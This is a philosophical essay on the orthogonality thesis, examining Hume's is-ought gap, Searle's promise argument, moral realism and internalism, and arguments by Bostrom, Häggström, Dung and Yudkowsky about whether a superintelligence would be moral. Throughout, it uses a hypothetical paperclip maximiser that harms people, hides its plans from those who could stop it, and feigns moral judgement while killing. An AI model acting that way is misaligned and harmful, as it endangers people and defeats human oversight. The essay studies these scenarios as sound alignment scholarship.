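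Normative ideas also enter the argument less visibly, through decision theory, which people use to predict what an AI will do. According to decision theory, agents should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Müller and Cannon point out that this is a theory of how people should decide, and that it isn't much use for predicting what they do, because they often decide differently. Yet writers on AI risk work out what would be best for an AI with a certain goal and conclude that it will do that.

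This method is reasonable for an agent that is very good at choosing means to its goals. A chess player who faces a strong program expects it to find the best move, and is usually right. But the forecast then depends on the factual premise that the AI will choose roughly as the theory recommends.

That premise may hold only in part. For example, an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money for certain to someone who offers it the right set of bets, which gives it a reason to make its beliefs consistent. Bostrom argues that this reason is weak for an agent that never bets or doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, because it would lose little by leaving its beliefs as they are and would save some effort.

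Philosophers also disagree about which theory of rational choice is correct, and sometimes the forecast depends on the answer. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser, can read its goal, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips.

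Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Häggström thinks the maximiser would obey under either theory. But it seems the maximiser would refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach that is partly meant to make an agent immune to blackmail.

Häggström suggests that working out which theory is correct might be crucial for predicting a superintelligence's behavior, because almost any agent would find it useful to become more rational. That would be true if intelligent machines tended to arrive at the correct theory. If they keep whichever one they acquired in training, a forecaster needs to find out which theory the machine follows, whether or not it is correct.

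## How to judge what an is-ought argument shows

People often defend the orthogonality thesis by pointing out that nobody can get an "ought" from an "is". The phrase comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which also contains separate doctrines about motivation and reason. People tend to conflate the three, but each supports a different claim about AI, so it matters which one an argument uses.

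### Three doctrines from one book

The is-ought gap is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, asks writers on morals to explain how an "ought" can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". The word "deduction" makes the gap a thesis about logic.

The claim that belief is inert is about what moves people to act. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argues that reason alone never does. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to pay what he owes, and a man who didn't care about his debts wouldn't act on the total. Hume accepts that a belief can awaken a desire, as when you learn that a fruit is delicious and start to want it, but only in a creature already disposed to want such things. He counts benevolence and kindness to children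 among the instincts people are born with. Someone with those instincts is moved by learning that a child is in danger, but a machine without them could believe the same thing and keep making paperclips.

Instrumentalism about reason holds that final ends can't be rationally criticized. Its best-known statement is Hume's remark that he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He thinks people can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as a fear of something that doesn't exist does, or when the person chooses means that won't work. Even then, he adds, it is strictly the false judgement that is unreasonable, not the desire.

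| Doctrine | What it is about | Does it support the normative claim? | Does it support the descriptive claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-ought gap | What follows from what | Only with a further premise about what reason consists of | No, although a weaker point about factual questions does |
| Inertness of belief | What moves agents | Not by itself, since reason might require things that no belief can make anyone do | Yes, by blocking the objection that enough knowledge would give any machine good motives |
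| Instrumentalism | What reason can criticise | Yes, it implies the normative claim | No, since a goal that reason can't criticise might still be impossible to build into a machine |

Someone can accept one of these doctrines and reject another. Suppose a man believes that he ought to visit his dying father but has no motivation to go. A philosopher who accepts the inertness of belief and rejects instrumentalism can explain why he stays at home and still think him irrational. Another philosopher might accept the is-ought gap and reject the inertness of belief. She would agree that nobody can deduce the duty from descriptive facts alone, but she would expect anyone who recognized the duty to feel motivated to fulfill it. She could therefore still expect a superintelligence to become good.

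Some of Hume's opponents thought that right and wrong were eternal relations, which every rational being could perceive and which bound even God. Hume replied that proving these relations exist was not enough, because "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." His opponents also had to show that the relations would influence every well-disposed mind, however different those minds were in other ways. He thought that nobody could know this without experience of those minds. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence must act on the moral truths it discovers also has to show that those truths would influence it, and can't assume that it is well-disposed to begin with.

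### Prior's tea-drinkers

Premises entail a conclusion if, by logic alone, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "It is sunny" doesn't entail "I ought to go outside". The conclusion does follow if we add the premise "I ought to go outside whenever it is sunny", but that premise already contains an "ought".

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published what looked like a simple counterexample to the is-ought gap. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's 2023 book of the same name, presents it as a pair of arguments, which go roughly as follows:

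- The English often drink tea. So either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- The English don't often drink tea. Either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. If the either-or sentence counts as a claim about what ought to be, the argument that ends with it derives an "ought" from a fact. If the sentence counts as factual, the argument that uses it as a premise does.

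Nobody would act on this argument, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it. Pigden's answer, from 1989, is to replace the moral words with arbitrary ones. "The English often drink tea, so either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" is just as valid as the original, so the original's validity doesn't depend on the words "ought to be shot". In the other argument, those words already appear in a premise. Pigden takes the is-ought gap to be one case of a general rule that a valid argument can't produce anything substantial that wasn't in its premises. By the same rule, premises that have nothing to do with hedgehogs can't lead to substantial conclusions about them.

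Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, objects that this treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Many logicians treat it as a logical word like "all" or "possibly", and Pigden's rule doesn't cover those. Her repair uses a standard logic of obligation, in which we mark some possible worlds as superb, meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in every superb world. A sentence is normative if we could turn it from true to false just by changing which worlds count as superb, and factual otherwise.

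Suppose there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of whether the English often drink tea and whether someone shoots all the New Zealanders. At least one world must be superb, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to choose the superb ones. "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" is true only if they are shot in every superb world. They are shot in two of the four worlds, so the sentence is true when the superb worlds are either or both of those two, which is 3 of the 15 choices.

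| Sentence | True on how many choices if the English often drink tea? | True on how many if they don't? |
|---|---|---|
| The English often drink tea | 15 | 0 |
| All New Zealanders ought to be shot | 3 | 3 |
| Either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot | 15 | 3 |

The either-or sentence is normative, because in a world without much tea its truth depends on which worlds are superb. Russell proves that factual premises never entail a normative conclusion unless they make it true whichever worlds are superb. The argument from English tea-drinking falls under this exception, since its premise makes the either-or sentence true on all 15 choices of superb worlds. The two premises of the argument that ends with the shooting are true together on only 3 choices, so they aren't purely factual and the argument isn't a counterexample either.

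The exception also covers cases that rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which many philosophers accept. If the principle is true, the fact that nobody can now save the passengers of the Titanic entails that it is not the case that a machine ought to save them now. George Mavrodes raised this sort of example in 1964, and Russell accepts that the inference is valid. No possible world contains the rescue, so no superb world does. The slogan that you can never get an "ought" from an "is" is therefore slightly too strong, at least if claims about what nobody ought to do count as "ought" claims.

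However, the exception can't pick out a final goal. In Russell's logic, a consistent set of facts entails that something ought to happen only if those facts imply that it happens in every possible world, and nobody needs a goal of bringing about what will happen anyway. Suppose a machine saves lives in one possible world but lets people die and makes paperclips in another. Counting only the paperclip world as superb would make "the machine ought to save lives" false without changing any fact.

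### Ought the paperclip maximiser to get steel?

A hypothetical imperative is an "ought" that holds for someone given an end they have and the facts about means to it. It looks like an easy way across the gap:

1. The machine wants there to be as many paperclips as possible.
2. It cannot make paperclips without steel.
3. So the machine ought to get steel.

Lines 1 and 2 are factual. One is about the machine and the other is about manufacturing. Line 3 contains an "ought", and we need to know how it got there. If the argument relies on an unstated rule about taking the means to one's ends, that rule could be either of these:

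- If an agent wants an end, it ought to take the necessary means.
- An agent ought to be such that, if it wants an end, it takes the necessary means.

The two sound almost the same. Let W stand for "the machine wants paperclips", S for "the machine gets steel" and O for "it ought to be that". Taking it for granted that steel is necessary, the rules are:

W → O(S)

O(W → S)

If we add the rule W → O(S), line 3 follows, because W is true. But the "ought" comes from the rule, which is not one of the facts in lines 1 and 2. The rule is also hard to believe, as the case of the stolen sapphire ring showed. Finlay points out that even giving up the plan wouldn't count as obeying the rule, since dropping the end is not an option under it.

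With O(W → S), reason requires only the whole conditional, and line 3 doesn't follow. The rule forbids only the combination of wanting paperclips and not getting steel. The machine can therefore comply either by getting steel or by dropping the goal of making paperclips.

If the machine can't drop its goal, W is true in every possible world, so the machine can comply only by getting steel, and O(S) follows after all. A machine that could get steel only by stripping hospitals would then be obligated to strip them, just because somebody had built it with a goal it couldn't change. This strange result is a reason to doubt that O(W → S) is a genuine "ought" either. But even here the argument has an "ought" among its premises.

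Line 3 can follow from facts alone if it only means that the machine ought to get steel *in order that* there be more paperclips. Finlay thinks such sentences presuppose an end without recommending it. Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, build a formal system on this idea. They borrow his example of Max, who ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest. It doesn't follow that Max ought, all things considered, to do so. Their system treats the connection between action and goal as causal. To test it, we suppose that the agent does the action and work out whether the goal comes about.

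Even here the facts don't always determine what the agent ought to do. In another of Yan and He's examples, a doctor tells an overweight man to lose weight. Exercise and pills would both work, but the pills have side effects, so Yan and He conclude that he ought to exercise in order to lose weight. To reach this conclusion, they add a ranking in which side effects are the worst outcome. Without the ranking, the causal facts show only that both methods work. Similarly, the machine could get steel by buying scrap metal or melting down ambulances, and which it "ought" to do depends on whether anything besides paperclips counts.

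The argument does not establish which end to pursue on any of these readings. It works equally well with cured patients in place of paperclips and penicillin in place of steel. Line 1 describes what the machine wants, and no later line addresses whether it should want that. So even a proof that hypothetical imperatives cross the is-ought gap would not affect the normative claim, because a nurse and a poisoner could use such imperatives equally well.

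### Does the gap prove the normative claim?

Imagine an agent that knows every fact and never makes a logical mistake, but accepts no claims about what it ought to do. Someone tells it that it ought to care about suffering. No list of facts entails this claim, so the agent can keep rejecting it without contradicting itself. If such an agent is possible, it seems that reason can't require it to have any final goal.

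The argument works if reason consists only of knowing facts and deducing what follows from them. But everybody reasons from some starting points that they didn't deduce from anything else, and one of these could be a basic truth about which ends are required, such as "agony is bad, whoever feels it". The agent in the example would then be missing a truth that nobody could deduce from the facts it accepts.

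Other gaps of the same kind show why this reply is serious. Russell proves that premises about the past and present don't entail conclusions about the future, with a similar exception, and that particular facts don't entail general laws. A hot stove may have burned you every time you touched it, but it doesn't follow logically that it will burn you tomorrow. Touching it for that reason would still be unreasonable. So reason can require people to believe things their evidence doesn't entail.

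Pigden uses the same comparison to show that the is-ought gap doesn't support the idea that moral claims are neither true nor false. Nobody infers from the gap between past and future that there are no truths about the future. He also separates logical entailment from other kinds of necessity. "The glass contains water" doesn't logically entail "the glass contains hydrogen", although water can't exist without hydrogen. In the same way, melting down a city for wire might necessarily be wrong, given what it does to the inhabitants, even if nobody could deduce that by logic alone.

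A defender of the normative claim can answer that the stove is a bad comparison. People who refuse to learn from experience make bad forecasts and suffer burns they wanted to avoid. A machine that rejects "agony is bad" may never make a bad forecast or end up with fewer paperclips as a result. This difference is real, and it is fair to ask moral realists how anyone finds out which moral claims are basic truths. But the answer works only if a mistake of reason always leads to a bad forecast or a frustrated goal, and realists deny that, so the dispute is now about instrumentalism rather than the is-ought gap.

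The gap even creates a difficulty for people who use it to argue that reason leaves every goal open. In Russell's logic, denying an "ought" is normative as well, since changing the superb worlds can change whether the denial is true. The normative claim is a denial of this kind, because it implies that reason doesn't require saving lives, making paperclips or anything else as a final goal. If what reason requires is a matter of what agents ought to do, purely factual premises don't entail the normative claim either, except about goals that nobody could achieve. The existence of the gap is itself a fact about logic, so arguing from it to the normative claim is an attempt to derive a normative conclusion from a factual premise.

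The is-ought gap is still useful against arguments that move from facts to an "ought" without a premise connecting them. For example, the fact that cooperation has evolved in many species doesn't by itself show that every rational agent ought to cooperate. That conclusion needs a premise connecting what evolved with what agents ought to do, and the reader can ask what supports it. If the premise is missing, the argument fails, but this doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

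### Searle's five dollars

The most famous attempt to cross the gap uses a promise. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a man called Jones saying some words and ends with what Jones ought to do:

| Step | What Searle adds to reach it |
|---|---|
| Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars" | Nothing, since this is the starting point |
| Jones promised to pay Smith | A fact about English, and the fact that Jones was speaking seriously, knew what he was doing, wasn't acting in a play, and so on |
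| Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay | The definition of a promise |
| Jones is under an obligation to pay | Nothing has cancelled the obligation |
| Jones ought to pay | No other consideration interferes |

Searle says that none of the additions is a moral premise. He also says that the conclusion isn't a hypothetical imperative, because Jones ought to pay whether or not paying would get him something he wants.

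The obvious objection is that Searle tacitly assumes the moral principle that people ought to keep their promises. He answers that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because calling something a promise already grants that the speaker ought to keep it, other things being equal. He thinks people miss this because they confuse the principle with the question of whether we ought to have an institution of promising at all. That question is asked from outside the institution, whereas his argument is made within it.

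Another objection is that the phrase "other things being equal" conceals a value judgement. Searle accepts that we may have to make one if somebody gives a reason why Jones shouldn't pay. But often nobody has such a reason, and then there is nothing to evaluate. If this doesn't satisfy the critic, Searle is willing to move the phrase into the conclusion. The argument would then prove only that Jones ought to pay, other things being equal, which is still an "ought" statement.

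Searle also considers an anthropologist who watches English speakers and goes through the same steps without evaluating anything. She concludes only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. Searle correctly replies that her version doesn't show that his own fails. But she knows every fact that Searle starts with, and she can describe the rules of promising without accepting them. It takes a further argument to show that anyone has a reason to follow those rules, as it does with the rules of chess in Enoch's example.

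Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, finds a related problem in Searle's later work. Searle came to think that a string of sounds counts as an English sentence, or as a promise, only because people collectively accept it as one, and that all facts of this sort bring rights and obligations with them. If statements about rights and obligations are evaluative, as Searle believes, then even "Jones said, 'I hereby promise'" is evaluative, and the argument starts from an evaluative premise. Tsohatzidis also argues that some promises create no obligation, which would make the argument invalid.

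Even if Searle can answer all this and has derived an "ought" from an "is", his argument doesn't show which agents people can build. Suppose a paperclip maximiser tells its guards, "I hereby promise to leave the hospital's steel alone," and all the conditions for a promise hold. By Searle's argument, the machine ought to leave the steel alone. But it could agree with all five steps of the argument and still melt down the beds. To refute the descriptive claim, a critic would have to show that no intelligent agent could reach the conclusion and fail to act on it. That seems hard to show, because people break promises they know they ought to keep.

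Searle's success wouldn't refute the normative claim either. Only people who make promises acquire these obligations, and paying Smith five dollars isn't a final goal that reason requires of every agent. As Tsohatzidis explains, Searle later used promises to argue that people have reasons for action that don't depend on their desires. On this view, Jones has a reason to pay even if he no longer wants to, and he can hardly fail to recognise it, since he deliberately created it. If Searle is right, anyone who bases the normative claim on instrumentalism, the idea that all reasons come from desires, needs a better argument for the claim, though Searle still wouldn't have shown that there is a goal every agent must have.

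### A machine built from factual questions

Yudkowsky uses Hume's distinction for a different purpose. He leaves open whether anyone can derive an "ought" from facts, and relies only on the point that people can settle some questions, such as whether it is sunny, without considering what ought to be. If every question a paperclip maximiser has to answer is of this kind, it needs no views about what it ought to do.

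Yudkowsky prefers to picture such a machine as having nothing that plays the part "is better" plays in our thinking. It calculates how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce a lot of them, and both are factual questions. He also describes a simpler picture, in which "makes more paperclips" plays that part. This picture can lead us to imagine that the machine has a rival set of values, and to ask why something so clever doesn't notice that ours are better justified.

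When a paperclip-maximizing machine takes a person apart for their atoms, an observer learns that doing so leads to more paperclips, but not whether it was right. The act doesn't express disagreement with anyone about the value of human life. The same applies when the machine rewrites its own code, because it selects the new code by how many paperclips would result, without evaluating whether the code is justified. So the fact that a brilliant machine keeps making paperclips doesn't show that making paperclips is as good a goal as any other.

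This is an is-ought argument for the descriptive claim, so not every appeal to Hume's distinction is about what reason requires. The argument doesn't depend on the is-ought gap. Even if Searle were right that some "ought" conclusions follow from facts, a machine could know the facts and never draw those conclusions. Similarly, most people who understand arithmetic don't know the millionth prime number and never feel the need to work it out.

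Yudkowsky exaggerates slightly when he describes the machine as made entirely of factual questions. A machine that only answered questions would print "plan 7 produces the most paperclips" and stop. Somebody also has to connect it to the world so that it carries out the plan that it predicts will produce the most paperclips. In Hume's terms, that connection functions as a desire. The argument still holds because the connection isn't a belief about what the machine ought to do.

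A more important assumption is that good prediction doesn't require moral knowledge. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes this for the sake of argument. It is easy to accept for predicting how often a factory will break down, but a powerful machine would also have to predict the behavior of guards, voters and judges, who often act on their moral beliefs. The usual answer is that the machine needs to know only what people think is right, not what is right, just as an atheist historian can predict that a medieval monk will eat fish on Friday.

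The historian's method might not always be enough. The best way to predict what a working calculator will show for 317 × 46 is to do the multiplication, because calculators are built to get it right. Similarly, suppose that there are moral truths and that people slowly get better at recognising them over the centuries. The best way for a machine to predict what people will think about the treatment of animals in 300 years might then be to work out the truth about the treatment of animals. A machine that couldn't do this would make worse forecasts than one that could. A critic of the strong form of the thesis needs to find a case like this, where a lack of moral understanding makes a machine less capable.

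This works only if moral realism is true, human opinion follows the moral truth fairly reliably, and there is no other good way to make the forecast. The last condition is doubtful. An engineer could predict the calculator's display by tracing the current through its circuits, without knowing that the circuits were multiplying. A machine might similarly predict moral opinion from psychology and history. It also wouldn't need to forecast opinion 300 years from now to get past a guard tonight.

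Even if all the conditions hold, it follows only that the machine would benefit from knowing moral truths. It could learn them to improve its forecasts, just as it learns physics to run its factories, and go on making paperclips. The objection would then refute the idea that the machine can do without moral knowledge, but not the descriptive claim, unless such knowledge necessarily motivates anyone who has it.

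A critic could also argue that no question is purely factual, because answering any question well means following standards about what one ought to believe, such as giving more weight to better evidence. The machine does have to follow such standards to forecast well, but it needn't believe that it ought to follow them, just as a calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without having beliefs about them. Even if the machine did accept that it ought to believe what the evidence supports, it could carefully apply that rule to estimating how many paperclips could be made from a city.

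## How to check whether refuting the normative claim refutes the descriptive one

Suppose someone proves that reason requires every agent to try to prevent agony. The normative claim would be false. But a machine could still plan brilliantly while ignoring agony, and the proof would show only that it was making a mistake. To conclude that no such machine could exist, we need further premises about what intelligent minds learn and what motivates them.

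*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on LessWrong, tries to supply premises that connect the normative claim to the descriptive one. It assumes that there are moral facts, that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing something is morally wrong is a very good reason and motive for not doing it. It concludes that superintelligent agents will probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, and so will probably be moral.

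That is one of four ways to combine the two claims, and each has someone who defends it or comes close:

| | Accepts the descriptive claim | Rejects it, at least in a strong form |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the normative claim** | Reason requires no goal, and a brilliant machine could have almost any. Häggström comes close, since he doubts moral realism and defends the thesis | Reason requires no goal, but competition favours minds that value intelligence. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* comes close |
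| **Rejects the normative claim** | Reason requires some goal, but a brilliant machine could lack it. Dung argues that moral realism leaves room for such a machine, without saying that realism is true | Reason requires moral goals, and a superintelligence would very probably have them. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that realism leads here |

The right-hand column conflicts with the thesis less than it appears to. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. The post about moral realism acknowledges that its argument doesn't refute the weak claim that some possible agent would pursue paperclips. Both texts reject only stronger claims about which agents reflection, training or competition would produce.

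Moral realism also isn't quite the same as rejecting the normative claim, because there might be truths about right and wrong that people can ignore without being irrational, as Street suggested about a coherent Caligula. This distinction matters less than it seems for predicting a machine's behavior, because a machine that learned such truths and was motivated by them would behave well whether or not reason required it to.

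### From a required goal to a machine that has it

Anyone who wants to get from "reason requires this goal" to "a superintelligence would pursue it" needs four premises, and a fifth if the conclusion is supposed to reassure people. Here they are, each with a machine for which it fails:

| Premise | What it claims | A machine for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable | A sufficiently intelligent mind can find out what the required goal is | It finds ten consistent moral theories and has no way to tell which is true |
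| Learned | The machine would actually find out | It could work out the truth about ethics but spends its time on the price of steel |
| Motivating | Knowing the truth would give it some motive to act | It writes the best ethics paper in history and is completely unmoved |
| Overriding | That motive would outweigh all its others | It is slightly reluctant to melt down an ambulance, and melts it down |
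| Protective | Pursuing the goal wouldn't destroy humanity | It learns that only pleasure matters and replaces people with something that feels more of it |

To refute the weakest form of the descriptive claim, a critic must show that the first four premises hold for every possible superintelligence, or nearly every one. To show that people are safe, the critic needs all five to hold, but only for the machines people actually build, which is much easier to establish. The premises must also hold before such a machine takes over the world.

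Häggström combines most of these premises in what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires moral realism, a form of cognitivism on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth, and a form of internalism on which any such agent that knows the truth must act on it. He accepts that if all three hold, most of his defence of the paperclip maximiser fails, and the machine will give up its goal unless morality happens to demand paperclips. He also remarks that such a universe would be very benign, since its laws of nature would allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that any matter intelligent enough would push the world towards the good.

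Häggström's versions of cognitivism and internalism are much stronger than the usual ones. Cognitivism is normally the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, and it doesn't imply that anyone can discover which are true. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines motivational internalism as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgement and "at least a minimal motivation" to act accordingly. A stronger motivation can override a minimal one. For example, many people sincerely think they should give more to charity and feel some pull to do it, but spend the money on something else. So a philosopher can accept realism, cognitivism and internalism in their ordinary senses and still reject the Tall Order.

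The Tall Order also leaves out the protective premise. In the case from Bostrom's book where only pleasure matters, a machine that had to act on the moral truth would replace us all. Häggström points out that if the Tall Order is false, people might at least get to choose the machine's values when they design it. If it is true, they can't even keep one galaxy for themselves, because any machine intelligent enough will end up with the same goal.

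The argument on LessWrong is more modest, since it relies on tendencies rather than guarantees. But tendencies don't always add up along a chain. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and true moral beliefs is 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the correlation between true moral beliefs and good goals is also 0.5. The correlation between intelligence and good goals then has to lie in this range:

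0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

That is anything from −0.5 to 1. It could be negative if, for example, clever agents understood morality better but also needed other people less, and so came to care about them less. One commenter on the post similarly objects that each step describes a tendency that may be weak and that other factors may oppose, so the word "likely" in the conclusion doesn't follow.

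Another commenter disputes the step from belief to motive. Believing that there is an objectively privileged moral system in which killing is wrong is not the same as believing that killing is wrong, and neither belief is the same as not killing. An atheist can know that a religious law forbids eating pork and still order pork sausages. A moral realist will answer that morality isn't just another code that some people follow. That is true if realism is true, but the machine must also treat morality as more than a code for the belief to motivate it.

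### Several places where a goal could settle

The orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are not the only options. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's final goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals whenever the AI revises it. He asks where the point could come to rest:

| Where a goal can settle | What this amounts to |
|---|---|
| Almost anywhere | The orthogonality thesis |
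| Only on the goal that true morality prescribes | The Tall Order |
| In several places | An intermediate case |
| Nowhere | The AI revises its goal for ever |

Suppose an AI that reflects for long enough always ends up with one of three goals: protecting everything that can suffer, learning as much as possible, or making copies of itself. Nobody could then build an AI that kept the goal of maximising paperclips after long reflection, so the descriptive claim would be false at the grade of reflective stability. The last two goals would still be bad outcomes for people. Häggström thinks that the main job of AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI good goals, would then be to work out which final goals are good and to give the AI a starting goal that would move towards one of them.

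Refuting the normative claim doesn't show which of these cases we are in. The goal that reason requires might be one of the three resting places, or AIs might never settle on it. Learning that there is only one resting place would reassure us only if we also knew what it was. If the argument from selection pressure is right, competition drives minds towards valuing intelligence itself, a goal that reason may not require of anyone and that may be no use to humans.

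Häggström adds that even under the Tall Order, agents might end up with different goals if true morality sometimes leaves a choice open and they settle it with different arbitrary tiebreakers. This variety would be harmless as long as every permitted option was good for people.

### Three ways out if beliefs can motivate

Bostrom used the Humean theory of motivation to support his thesis, but he gives three ways the thesis could still be true if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own. Each would make a different premise false in the argument that refuting Hume refutes the thesis.

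An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any motive that a moral belief produces, which would make the overriding premise false. For example, a machine might believe that it should spare a hospital and feel some reluctance to harm it, but want paperclips more.

Critics object that reflection can defeat even very strong desires. People have reasoned their way out of some of the disgust that evolution gave them, and a machine that once experienced pleasure might see that pleasure was more worth producing than paperclips. But people who overcome disgust usually do so with the help of other things they care about, such as fairness or a friend, and a machine that cares only about paperclips has no other concerns to draw on. Although this weakens the comparison, the objection assumes that moral beliefs can motivate without such help, and Bostrom has granted that for the sake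 of argument. The remaining dispute is about how strong the new motive would be.

Dung compares a paperclip maximiser's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody changes by thinking about them. The comparison partly supports the critics. A hunger striker still wants food but refuses it for a cause, so a moral belief can override a basic drive in at least some people. This doesn't show that a moral belief would override such a drive in every possible mind, and the descriptive claim requires only that there be some possible minds in which it wouldn't.

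Bostrom's next reply is that great intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs at all, which denies the learned premise. Even if every mind that believed "agony is bad, whoever feels it" tried to prevent agony, a machine could become brilliant at engineering and politics without forming that belief.

Bostrom also suggests that engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. A theory about how beliefs affect desires wouldn't apply to it. For example, a program might generate millions of plans, score each by a formula and carry out the highest scorer, with no internal state that could count as judging anything wrong. Bostrom says this helps his thesis only if someone could make such a system pursue any given goal. That condition is close to the thesis itself, so the suggestion is more useful as a warning against treating machines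 as people than as an independent argument.

The descriptive claim holds if at least one of the three ways works for each combination of goal and intelligence. To refute it, a critic has to show that all three fail for some combination. This is a lot to show, but it follows from the critic's conclusion that certain minds are impossible.

### Could a brilliant machine be blind to moral facts?

Even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, Bostrom replies, an excellent planner might lack the faculty needed to comprehend them.

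The claim that a machine could be morally blind and brilliant is hard to refute as a statement about what is possible. But a blind spot can make an agent worse at pursuing some goals. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, could be an excellent bridge engineer, but he would be bad at minimising the total pain in his life because he would keep moving painful appointments to Tuesday. So before accepting the claim, we should ask what the machine is trying to do and whether moral blindness would make it worse at that.

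A machine would need no moral insight to make paperclips on an empty planet, but according to one argument it would need some on Earth, because people will try to stop it from melting down their cities and it has to predict how. If moral truths shape what people do, a machine that can't understand them will predict people badly and fail. If it can understand them, and understanding them motivates it to act on them, it will become good, so people have nothing to fear in either case.

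This dilemma is clever, but the machine, like the atheist historian, may need to know only what people believe about right and wrong. It might also learn moral patterns without being able to state them, and this implicit knowledge may not be the full comprehension that is supposed to motivate it.

The dilemma also applies only to machines that need to predict people well. A machine wouldn't need to if its plan was too small for anyone to notice, or if the plan stayed hidden until it was too late to stop, although hiding it might take a good understanding of people. The machine people fear most, one so powerful that nothing humans did could affect it, wouldn't need to predict them either.

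Another objection to Bostrom's reply is that a superintelligence's general intelligence should extend to moral truth, as we would expect it to extend to black holes. It would certainly know calculus and that there can't be a married bachelor, neither of which it can learn by observation. If moral truths are similarly abstract, it should be able to find them too. We can imagine a superintelligence that misses only moral truths, but we shouldn't expect one, just as we wouldn't expect a genius to know everything except that evolution happened.

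A machine that denied evolution would make bad forecasts and so have reason to correct itself, but a purely moral mistake might never make its forecasts worse. Careful thought would help the machine remove contradictions from its moral views. But there may be many consistent sets of moral views, and a machine that starts near a false one could become more consistent without getting closer to the truth.

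A moral realist can reply that reasoning does more than remove contradictions. On this view, a good enough mind comes to see that agony is bad, just as a student comes to see why a proof works. If so, the knowable and learned premises look much more plausible. But even the student has to care enough about the proof to think it through. The reply also relies on a substantial theory of reasoning, and proving that reason *requires* us to care about agony doesn't prove that theory.

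### The machine that writes excellent ethics papers

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required is thereby motivated to do it. This seems to give critics of the thesis the link they need between moral judgment and motivation. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them, then internalism implies that it would be motivated to act on them.

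Dung thinks this argument misunderstands internalism. He notes that many philosophers hold only weaker versions of it. Some say that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence may be neither. Others say that the motivation is real but something else can defeat it. Dung nevertheless chooses to grant the strong version, which is harder for him to answer, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it.

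The standard objection to strong internalism is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but feels no motivation to follow it. An example might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people good advice. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Perhaps he uses "ought" to mean only "what other people call an obligation", or has never fully mastered the concept.

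A superintelligence could take the professor's place, saying "killing is wrong" and then turning everyone into paperclips. According to Dung, strong internalism implies that the machine wasn't sincere, which he calls "not comforting", but it doesn't rule out this scenario.

The point is easier to see with apologies. Suppose that, necessarily, whoever sincerely apologises is sorry. You couldn't make a man sorry by training him to recite perfect apologies. If he felt nothing, you would conclude that he hadn't sincerely apologised. In the same way, let J stand for "the machine sincerely judges that it ought to spare us" and M for "the machine is motivated to spare us". Strong internalism is:

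Necessarily, J → M

The optimist assumes J and infers M. Dung says that we could equally find that M is false and infer that J is false. The formula is compatible with both, and it doesn't tell us which machine we have. So philosophers who disagree about internalism can describe the same disaster in different words:

| View | What its defender would say about the machine |
|---|---|
| Externalism, which denies any necessary link between moral judgement and motivation | It knew that killing was wrong and didn't care |
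| Strong internalism | It never really judged that killing was wrong |
| Internalism about normal or rational agents | It judged that killing was wrong but wasn't the sort of agent that such judgements move |
| Internalism with defeasible motivation | It judged that killing was wrong and had some motive not to kill, but wanted paperclips more |

The best rejoinder is that strong internalism and moral realism together imply that Dung's machine is ignorant. If it is a fact that killing is wrong, and the machine doesn't genuinely believe it, then the machine lacks knowledge that most children have. But a superintelligence is supposed to surpass people in virtually every domain. So the machine isn't a superintelligence, and a real one would know that killing is wrong and be motivated not to kill.

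This may show that the machine shouldn't be called a "superintelligence", but it would be just as dangerous under another name. Dung argues that amoralists fall short of genuine moral judgement only because their judgements don't motivate them, which has nothing to do with their intelligence. The machine can instead believe that killing has "the feature that humans call wrongness", a description that applies to all the same acts as "wrong" does. With beliefs like this, it can predict juries' verdicts, pass ethics exams and write speeches, just as a man with no sense of humour could write a successful comedy if he knew what made audiences laugh.

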